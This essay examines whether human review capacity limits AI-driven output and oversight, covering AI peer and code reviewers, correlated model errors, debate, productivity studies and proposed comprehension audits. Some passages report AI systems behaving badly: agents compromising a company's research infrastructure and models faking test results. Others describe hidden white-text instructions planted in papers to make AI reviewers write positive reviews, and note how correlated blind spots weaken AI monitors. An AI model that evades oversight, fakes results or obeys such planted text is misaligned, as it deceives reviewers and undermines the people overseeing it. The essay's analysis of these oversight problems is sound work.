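Many requirements are never written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about faults in which software breaks an implicit rule. For example, an online shop might let a customer claim the same refund twice. The program doesn't crash, and if nobody has specified that each refund should happen only once, neither a proof nor a test will reveal the mistake. Anthropic tried four ways of finding such faults with language models, and the simplest worked best. Even so, someone who knows the business may have to decide whether an unexpected result is a fault.

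A specification usually covers only part of a report or analysis. A program can confirm that references exist, that quotations match their sources and that totals add up. If such checks settled 40 of the 100 claims in the 10,000-word report, they would save a reviewer 200 minutes, or about $167 of the $417 cost of verifying every claim. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the sources are reliable and whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

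A client can set some requirements in advance, such as which competitors a market analysis must cover and how recent its figures must be. An analysis can meet all of them and still give bad advice. The client may also not know what to ask for until a first draft shows what is missing, so somebody has to read the draft before the specification is complete.

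## Can AI systems do the reviewing?

A language model can also review the draft, and it goes through every word, whereas a person may read only a sample. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers for the AAAI-26 conference in less than a day, at under $1 a paper. At $50 an hour, $1 pays for 72 seconds of a human reviewer's time.

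An AI reviewer can save time even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose five of a team's 1,000 code changes contain serious faults, the rate of one in 200 assumed earlier. The AI reviewer flags four of the five, along with 5 percent of the sound changes. A person who reads only the 54 flagged changes spends 27 hours instead of 500, but never sees the fifth fault. Also, 50 of the 54 alarms are false, and someone who has dismissed 20 in a row may dismiss the next alarm without reading the change.

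### Reviews of scientific papers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most favourable results. It used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service started at Harvard that pays academics to comment on drafts before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good, with 88 percent of the authors who answered a survey rating theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

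GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI reviews with the human ones. Former journal editors also compared a sample without knowing which reviews were AI-written. The AI reviews were rated much better on every criterion. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. AI judges can favour AI-written prose, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and tested the effect.

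However, rapidPeer asks reviewers for comprehensive and helpful suggestions and tells them not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. A model could be excellent at suggesting improvements and still be unreliable at deciding what to accept. The study also didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

AAAI's organisers didn't let their system decide anything either. It examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and could search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft review. The final version had no score or recommendation and appeared beside at least two human reviews.

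In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. About 47 percent of the committee members who responded said the AI review had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to find, and 49 percent said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to respond, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

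Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 specialist scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60 percent on the three measures combined, compared with 48 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often significant. Most of their mistakes came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield, losing track of long papers and their supplementary files, or exaggerating small problems.

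Other comparisons have had conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria. How the AI was set up may explain part of the difference, since Biswas and colleagues found that simply asking an ordinary model to review a paper gives poor results.

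Measuring how often an AI reviewer agrees with human decisions wouldn't be enough to show whether it reviews well, because human reviewers often disagree with each other. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer that accepted as many papers as a committee but rejected half of that committee's choices might therefore be no worse than a second committee.

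### Authors who try to fool the reviewer

These studies used papers whose authors mostly had no reason to deceive a machine. Once a model's opinion affects acceptance, some authors will try to deceive it, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that this isn't hard. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews, some in white text on a white background. This can work because a model receives its instructions and the paper as one stream of text and may confuse the two. A conference can stop the white-text version by reading the words off an image of each page.

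It is harder to stop an author who runs the same reviewer before submitting and keeps rewording the paper until it passes. If the reviewer misses a fatal flaw 10 percent of the time, independently for each version, an author who tries 20 versions has an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass with the flaw still in it. Reviewing all 20 costs less than $20. A conference can hardly forbid authors from running an AI reviewer on their drafts, because careful authors do so to find mistakes.

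### Reviews of code

For code, companies have mostly measured false alarms. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. A system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had a *precision* of 75 percent, meaning a quarter of its comments were wrong. At Ericsson, developers rated 96 percent of another system's 206 findings as correct and 69 percent of those as important enough to fix, so they judged about a third of the findings to be wrong or not worth acting on.

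Neither figure measures how many faults the systems missed. A tool that made one correct comment a year would have a precision of 100 percent. To measure missed faults, researchers need code with known faults, either ones someone planted or ones that later caused a failure. Without such code, a team can't tell whether its reviewer catches four in five serious faults or one in five, and the time saved in the first example would be the same either way.

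The number of tokens AI review uses also varies with the quality of the code. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran four reviewing agents and one repairing agent on 465 agent-written pull requests, using three models. Each extra point on a ten-point scale of code quality was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 percent fewer tokens, which amounts to 22 to 35 percent fewer for a typical clean change than for a typical messy one. The agents worked longer on messy code, apparently because messy files tend to be large, but they didn't make more comments about it.

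### Judging which research is worth doing

Some reviews depend on judgement that no test can confirm. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models can recognise the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 percent of the time.

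The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60 percent of the time, and the worst did so 41 percent of the time. Luck could explain even the best result, because someone who guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40 and 60 percent, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60 on average. Fable 5 did show some signs of real ability, though. It scored only 48 percent at its lowest effort setting, and at full effort it reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

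The models did worst when both proposals answered the same question. They gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, even though they had seen the researchers' scoring guide, which said not to focus on that. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

Models that do well on other tests can still judge poorly on this one. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents, scored close to chance. The lowest score, 41 percent, may also be luck, or the model may consistently favour something that the researchers don't.

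The human standard is weak too. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53 percent of the time. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough to form a considered opinion.

### When two reviewers miss the same faults

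Since AI reviews are cheap, a team could simply buy more of them. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 1 percent. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 10 percent, and the second review adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

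*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 | Faults that only one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Adding AI reviewers may not help much either. Suppose that no current model can detect 8 percent of the faults, perhaps because they depend on an unwritten convention, and that each model misses about 2 percent of the rest at random. Each reviewer then misses about 10 percent of all faults. Two reviewers together miss just over 8 percent, and a hundred still miss 8 percent.

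Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 of them and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues found that criticisms overlapped 21 percent of the time between AI reviewers and 3 percent between human ones. The gap may be partly due to the instructions, which limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms and may have led them all to choose the most obvious problems. Overlap in what reviewers notice is also only indirect evidence about what they miss.

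An AI reviewer misses more faults when it resembles the system that produced the work. An agent fixes the faults it notices before it submits its code, so those that remain are largely ones it can't detect. A second copy of the same model may catch 90 percent of the faults that people planted in a test but far fewer of the ones the agent left behind. Using a model from another company should help, but models from different companies make similar errors, which suggests that the reviewer's errors still won't be independent of the agent's. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

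### Debate

A second model can also argue against the first. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge. Even a judge who couldn't do the task might be able to follow an argument about one disputed point. In the original theory, however, the honest side might need an infeasible amount of computation to win.

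Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this obstacle in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, and the judge needs far less. The task may include questions that only a person can answer, such as whether a source supports a claim. In the simplest version:

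1. One AI system, A, does the whole task and records every step, including the answer it expects a person to give to each question.
2. The other, B, searches the record and names a step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone. If it is wrong, B wins, and otherwise A wins.

Suppose the record has 10,000 steps and A has falsified one. A random sample would probably miss it, but B wins by finding it. The judge then has to read only the step B names and the earlier results that step uses. If A has been honest, every step B could name will hold up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is, provided a computer with access to those judgements could finish the task in polynomial time.

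People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol has A state the probability that a person would say yes. The judge tests a disputed probability by asking people the question several times. If shifting the probabilities by one percentage point can shift the conclusion's probability by *K* points, the number of answers needed grows with *K*². A conclusion that depends heavily on every one of 10,000 uncertain judgements would need so many answers that debate would save people no work.

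The theorem assumes that the task can be divided into steps small enough to judge separately, and that people judge those steps correctly on average. Adding up invoices fits these assumptions well. But the conclusion of a market analysis may depend on an overall impression of 40 sources, and nobody knows how to divide that into such steps.

B must also be able to find the false step. If A and B are copies of one model with the same blind spot, B may see nothing to challenge, and the judge will accept the mistake. A can also present an argument so tangled that B can tell it is wrong somewhere but not where, a problem that Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. In the 2023 protocol, B can find the error by redoing the computation, but only if A follows a procedure that B can carry out too. The proof assumes that both sides play as well as possible, which models trained to debate may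 not do.

### What is left for people

Somebody has to read the AI reviewer's report and decide which of its criticisms are right. The scientists in the *Nature*-family study spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, about nine and a half minutes each, including the time to rate them and write comments. An AI review contained 4.2 criticisms on average, so checking a whole review took about 40 minutes. The average paper had 8,820 words, which takes 37 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. Checking the review took about as long as reading the paper once, although it probably caught more problems than a single reading would.

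People also have to settle disagreements between reviewers, and the most useful pairs disagree most. In the table, two independent reviewers together miss only 10 of 1,000 faults, but 180 are flagged by only one of them. Someone has to check those 180, along with every false alarm that only one reviewer raised, to decide which are real faults. A team that accepts only the criticisms both reviewers make avoids this work but catches 810 faults, fewer than the 900 that either reviewer catches alone.

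Agreement between two reviewers is a poor guide to how many faults remain if both tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each finds 90 faults and they have 81 in common. A standard method borrowed from counting wild animals estimates the total as 90 × 90/81, or 100. Together they have found 99, so about one remains. But if both miss the same ten of 100 faults, they have all 90 in common, and the method gives a total of 90. The estimate is then that no faults remain, when there are ten.

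A team can get a better estimate by testing the reviewer on work whose faults it already knows. Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers and found that their five-stage system caught substantially more of them than a model with a simple prompt. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted faults, it probably catches between 83 and 94 percent of all faults of that kind. The team needs to keep the test cases secret and add new ones, because a model may have seen published examples during training. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, so someone should carefully read a random sample of the work the AI reviewer passed.

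Cases with known answers take a lot of time to produce when experts disagree. Going by the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe, researchers spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing the proposals to get 92 usable pairs, roughly an hour for each. Even then, other researchers disagreed with nearly a quarter of the answers.

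## Is human review capacity the limit on output and on oversight?

A *binding constraint* is the scarce input that limits the total, so adding more of anything else helps little. A bakery with a single oven won't sell much more bread by hiring people to knead dough. Human review is the binding constraint on output if AI-written work has to wait until somebody approves it. But a shortage of review can also weaken oversight without holding up output, because people can approve work they don't understand, and it still goes into use.

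### From lines of code to releases

The best evidence on output comes from software, because each stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who started using AI tools in 2022 or 2025. They compared each developer's weekly output with that of a similar developer exactly one year earlier, because developers in a same-year comparison group might have been using AI privately. People also tend to try new tools when they are already busy, so the comparison group included only developers who had submitted a pull request on the matching date.

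The table shows, in rounded figures, how much output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the program packaged for users.

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
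| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The study's headline figures of 180 percent for commits, 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases add together effects from different groups of developers. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, which can't issue releases themselves. Without those agents, the sum for commits is 145 percent, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

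Part of the increase may come from developers who were starting a busy period anyway. To estimate how much, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI. Developers' commits soon returned to normal after they started a paid GitHub subscription, but stayed 23 percent higher after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs, although Docker may save time.

The figures for releases are the least certain. Most developers had issued no releases in the weeks before adoption, so the researchers had to exclude those developers. Releases rose by 29 percent among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of GitHub's own agent or OpenAI's Codex. Each release also counts once, however many new features it contains, so developers may have put more work into each one without raising the count.

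### A limit on what more code can achieve

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. At each stage after the first, people combine the previous stage's output with further work, such as testing or review. When AI does some of that work, the useful amount is

min(*a*, *φ* × *h*)

where *a* is the amount that AI produces, *h* is the hours people spend reviewing it, and *φ* is the amount they can review in an hour. If a team spends five hours on review and gets through four changes an hour, 20 changes count, whether the agent wrote 20 or 200. By assumption, AI output that nobody reviews is worth nothing unless the stage needs no review at all.

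Suppose that AI multiplies one stage's output by *A*, while people do the same amount of work at the next stage as before. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

*G* = [*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The number *θ* measures how much a stage depends on the one before it. If the earlier stage produces 1 percent more, the later one initially produces *θ* percent more. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human work. When *σ* is 0, extra code can't make up for it at all, just as extra wheels can't make up for a missing car body. When *σ* is 1 or more, adding code can raise output without limit.

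When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *A*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *A* grows. The gain therefore approaches

(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

With *σ* = 0.25 and *θ* = 0.5, the exponent is −1/3 and the limit is 1.26, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 percent.

The value of 0.5 for *θ* is an illustration. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ*, which raise the limit for a single stage to 59 percent. But a release is five steps from a line of code, and some of the gain disappears at every step. With these values, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9.5 percent, and the 228 percent increase in code that came with autocomplete is already enough to raise them by 9.1 percent.

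These limits depend heavily on *σ*. If *θ* is 0.5, raising *σ* from 0.25 to 0.5 lifts the limit for one stage from 26 to 100 percent, and raising it to 0.75 lifts it to 700 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimated *σ* and *θ* from the results at only five stages and assumed that each had the same value at every stage. They call the exercise suggestive.

They also hold human work at the later stages fixed, although a developer who saves ten hours of coding could spend some of them on review. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20 percent, about twice the limit for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for reviewers. The limit can therefore move as AI takes on more of the process.

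This study did not measure how long people spent on review. The work between code and release also includes testing, combining changes and deciding when a product is ready. The evidence supports a human bottleneck somewhere after the code is written, and review is one likely place for it.

### New apps without new users

Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months, even though developers were releasing many more of them. This suggests that releases were not the last obstacle to getting more software into use. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store until early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to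 86 percent.

One explanation is that developers still have to test and improve an app before people want it, and AI hasn't sped this up enough. Another is weak demand, because people have limited time for apps and a page of search results shows only a few. If demand is the limit, faster review would lead to more apps but not more use of them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

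They conclude that the extra apps aren't giving small groups of users something better suited to them, but the figures leave room for doubt. If new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Ratings are also a weak measure of how useful an app is, and software that companies write for their own staff never appears in these stores.

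### A race between two costs

Catalini and colleagues make the much broader claim that people's capacity to verify work will limit growth throughout the economy. Their model compares the falling cost of automating work with the high cost of verifying it. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the *measurability gap*, which they expect to widen. The model uses the two costs to sort work into four kinds, shown here with an example of each.

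| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone": matching invoices to payments | "Runaway risk zone": long-range forecasts |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan zone": repairing a leaking pipe | "Pure tacit zone": building trust between rival teams |

The runaway risk zone worries Catalini and colleagues most, because a company there can gain from using unchecked work while other people bear part of the harm. The earlier 10,000-word report costs $452 to read and verify. Suppose an unchecked report has a 5 percent chance of causing $20,000 of damage, $5,000 of which would fall on the company that wrote it. Checking would prevent an average of $1,000 of damage, which is more than it costs, but only $250 of that would be the company's own loss, so the company is better off not checking. Catalini and colleagues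 propose stronger liability rules to make companies pay for more of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the number of capable reviewers to shrink. Junior staff develop judgement by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, fewer of them become experts. They call this the "missing junior loop". Suppose a company has 100 experts, loses 10 percent every year and used to train ten replacements a year. If it now trains only two a year, it will have 92 experts after one year, 67 after five and 48 after ten. The company might not notice the shortage until the training it needed was years overdue. Meanwhile, senior staff write down what they know, and companies use these records to train the systems that replace those staff.

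Catalini and colleagues base their argument for these trends on how people learn and how computing costs fall. They introduce the two cost curves without giving measurements of either. To confirm that the gap is widening, someone would have to track the cost of checking the same kind of work over several years. For some work, such as theorems with machine-checked proofs, that cost has already dropped.

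The claim that trainees can't learn in another way is also an assumption. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked AI only about concepts scored as well on the quiz as the average programmer who worked without AI. Catalini and colleagues themselves think that simulated practice could speed up training, and that companies could keep pace by investing in better tools for monitoring AI. They are more sceptical about AI reviewers, which can share the blind spots of the systems they check.

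### What AI companies report

The companies that build the strongest models also rely on them to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

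Anthropic expects that once AI-written code is as good as human-written code, engineers will stop writing code and only review it. It says human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. It also reports that AI-written and human-written code were already about equal in quality. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had already become the constraint inside the company.

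An automated reviewer now checks proposed changes at Anthropic before they can merge. Anthropic tested the tool on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool is a useful addition to human review, but it would also have missed about two thirds of them.

OpenAI's researchers also delegate much of their work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who only watched agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Someone who intervened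 was paying attention, but may have reacted to an error message without reading any code.

Neither company's figures show how much of the output people read or understood. Bodkin and colleagues cite a later report in which Anthropic classified Claude as leading 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. A person could do all three while knowing little about how the code worked.

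Progress has sped up less than code production. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Limited review capacity is only one possible reason for the difference. Experiments also need computing power, and someone has to choose which ones to run.

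People disagree about how much these other limits matter. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doing the human work five times as fast would be enough.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Outsiders can't see how closely AI companies read their code, but many AI developers also run public projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 of these, from 224 organisations, and compared January to March 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. They detected AI from labels that some tools leave in the code's history, so their figures for AI use are minimums. They looked separately at 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in one quarter, which they took as a sign of automation.

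| Pull requests | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 reviewed lines, early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Signs of AI | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary contributors' code was reviewed about as often as before, but the reviews contained far fewer comments for the amount of code. This drop in comments was similar in the 332 projects that were active throughout. In those projects, however, the review rate for the high-volume accounts was 44 percent in June 2026, so much of the overall decline in their review rate came from changes in which projects were active.

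Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. The increase was larger for those with detected AI use, but the others also more than doubled their output, perhaps because some of them used AI that wasn't detected.

Comments per line fell mostly because pull requests got larger. Bodkin and colleagues' monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per pull request fell from 1.5 to 1.1. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers may have good reason to skip. Automated tools may also have caught small problems before a person looked. The figures are consistent with reviewers paying less attention, as Bodkin and colleagues suggest, but comments measure attention only indirectly.

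### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to measure understanding directly. Outside experts would pick a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. The audits would take place at the leading AI companies, where unnoticed errors could carry over into later models.

1. Auditors spend about two weeks learning how the company works, then follow its projects and releases.
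2. They choose a piece of work, either at random or because something suggests that nobody has read it closely.
3. They study the code, experiments and records before telling the team.
4. They question the team for up to 90 minutes, at short notice. The team may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.
5. They grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the team can appeal.

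At least one person on the team has to understand each important aspect of the work. The team needs to understand the design, the code and the decisions behind them thoroughly, and to know the results well. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

After a failure, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work until the team fills the gap in its knowledge. If a unit fails repeatedly, the company suspends that unit's right to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. The company may not punish individuals for these failures or mark down their performance reviews.

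Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built a program that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Its leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where that happens, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished model could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has. People had reviewed every pull request and the automated tests had passed, but the team fails the audit.

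The audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of the work would fail, auditors need 17 random audits for a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. For a 90 percent chance, they need 22 audits if a tenth would fail and 45 if a twentieth would. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. The audits also leave most of the work unexamined. If 100 of a company's 1,000 pieces of work would fail, 22 random audits would find about two of them.

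The proposed trial would consist of 22 audits over about three months. Two auditors would spend around 1,000 hours on it, or 45 hours an audit, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours in total. One criterion for success is that auditors who grade the same work separately agree at least 90 percent of the time. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the trial found no failures, this could mean either that staff understood their work or that the test was too easy.

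They also discuss several objections:

- *Teams could cram.* The short notice limits this, and auditors look for records showing that someone understood the work when they approved it. A quick learner might still pass.
- *Auditors may not be independent.* Few organisations have the expertise, and most depend on AI companies for access or income. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a law that requires outside audits and stops companies from choosing their own auditors.
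- *Individuals could take the blame for systems they can't control.* The rules against punishment should help, though a team that holds up a major release may suffer in less formal ways.
- *AI could do the checking.* Bodkin and colleagues reply that people should stay responsible until there is strong evidence that AI review is safe enough.

A team can also understand its work and still be wrong. In another invented case, an engineer reruns a test after an odd result, reports only the second run, and admits to having no good reason for leaving out the first. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the auditors are testing understanding rather than the quality of the research. A company would still need other checks on whether the work is correct.

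### Is review capacity fixed?

The open-source figures show that review can expand. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of human comments in the projects roughly doubled, partly because the number of active projects grew. But the amount of reviewed code rose about 4.5 times.

Teams can move people from writing to reviewing. If developers spend a quarter of their time on review, they could at most quadruple their review time by doing nothing else. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers miss more when they read for hours at a stretch. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends a similar shift, along with smaller teams and AI help with approvals. Smaller teams spend less time on coordination, but they also have fewer people who know the code well enough to review a colleague's changes.

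Companies can also reduce the number of items that reach a reviewer by filtering out failures automatically, but only where a computer can apply the standard. Bhati describes a system at Meta that writes tests for existing programs. In one evaluation, 75 percent of its tests compiled, 57 percent passed reliably and 25 percent covered code that earlier tests had missed. A program can check all three criteria, so engineers don't have to look at the three quarters that are rejected. In a wider trial, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests that the system recommended.

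Bhati also argues for matching the amount of review to the risk, which saves time without much loss of safety if the team judges the risks correctly.

The effects of these methods multiply. If a team doubled its review hours, exempted half of its changes from close reading and used better tools to halve the time for the rest, it could handle eight times as many changes, enough to match the growth in lines per engineer at Anthropic. But if its output grew 3.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate of AI computing supply, the extra capacity would last only about 20 months. The team couldn't double its review hours many more times, so further growth would have to come from exempting more work or relying more on automated checks.

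Training new reviewers would help for longer, but it takes years. A company can also slow production to the pace of review, as some journals and open-source projects do when they limit submissions. This protects oversight without new technology, but a company that does it alone may lose business to competitors.

### Output can grow while oversight shrinks

Review limits output only as long as a company requires it before merging code. Demirer and colleagues' model gives unreviewed AI output no value, but a team can merge code that nobody has read, and customers can use it the same day. Suppose a team can carefully review 100 changes a week and its agents write 300. If the team merges only reviewed changes, output stays at 100. If it merges everything, output triples, but only a third of it has had careful review. At the software company that ordered its developers to double their output,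 nearly a third of pull requests eventually had no human review.

Better models make it more tempting to skip review, because reading is less likely to save time when faults are rare. But oversight also has to catch the rare cases when an AI system does something its developers didn't intend, such as faking a test result. Bodkin and colleagues note that researchers who don't know what their agents have produced are less likely to notice such cases. A low rate of ordinary bugs is weak evidence that this behaviour is also rare, especially if the agent's work looks correct.

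Companies sometimes give up output to keep control. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after seeing early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, but researchers used more on other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. The restriction therefore slowed work on the riskiest model but barely reduced the total computing power used for these experiments.
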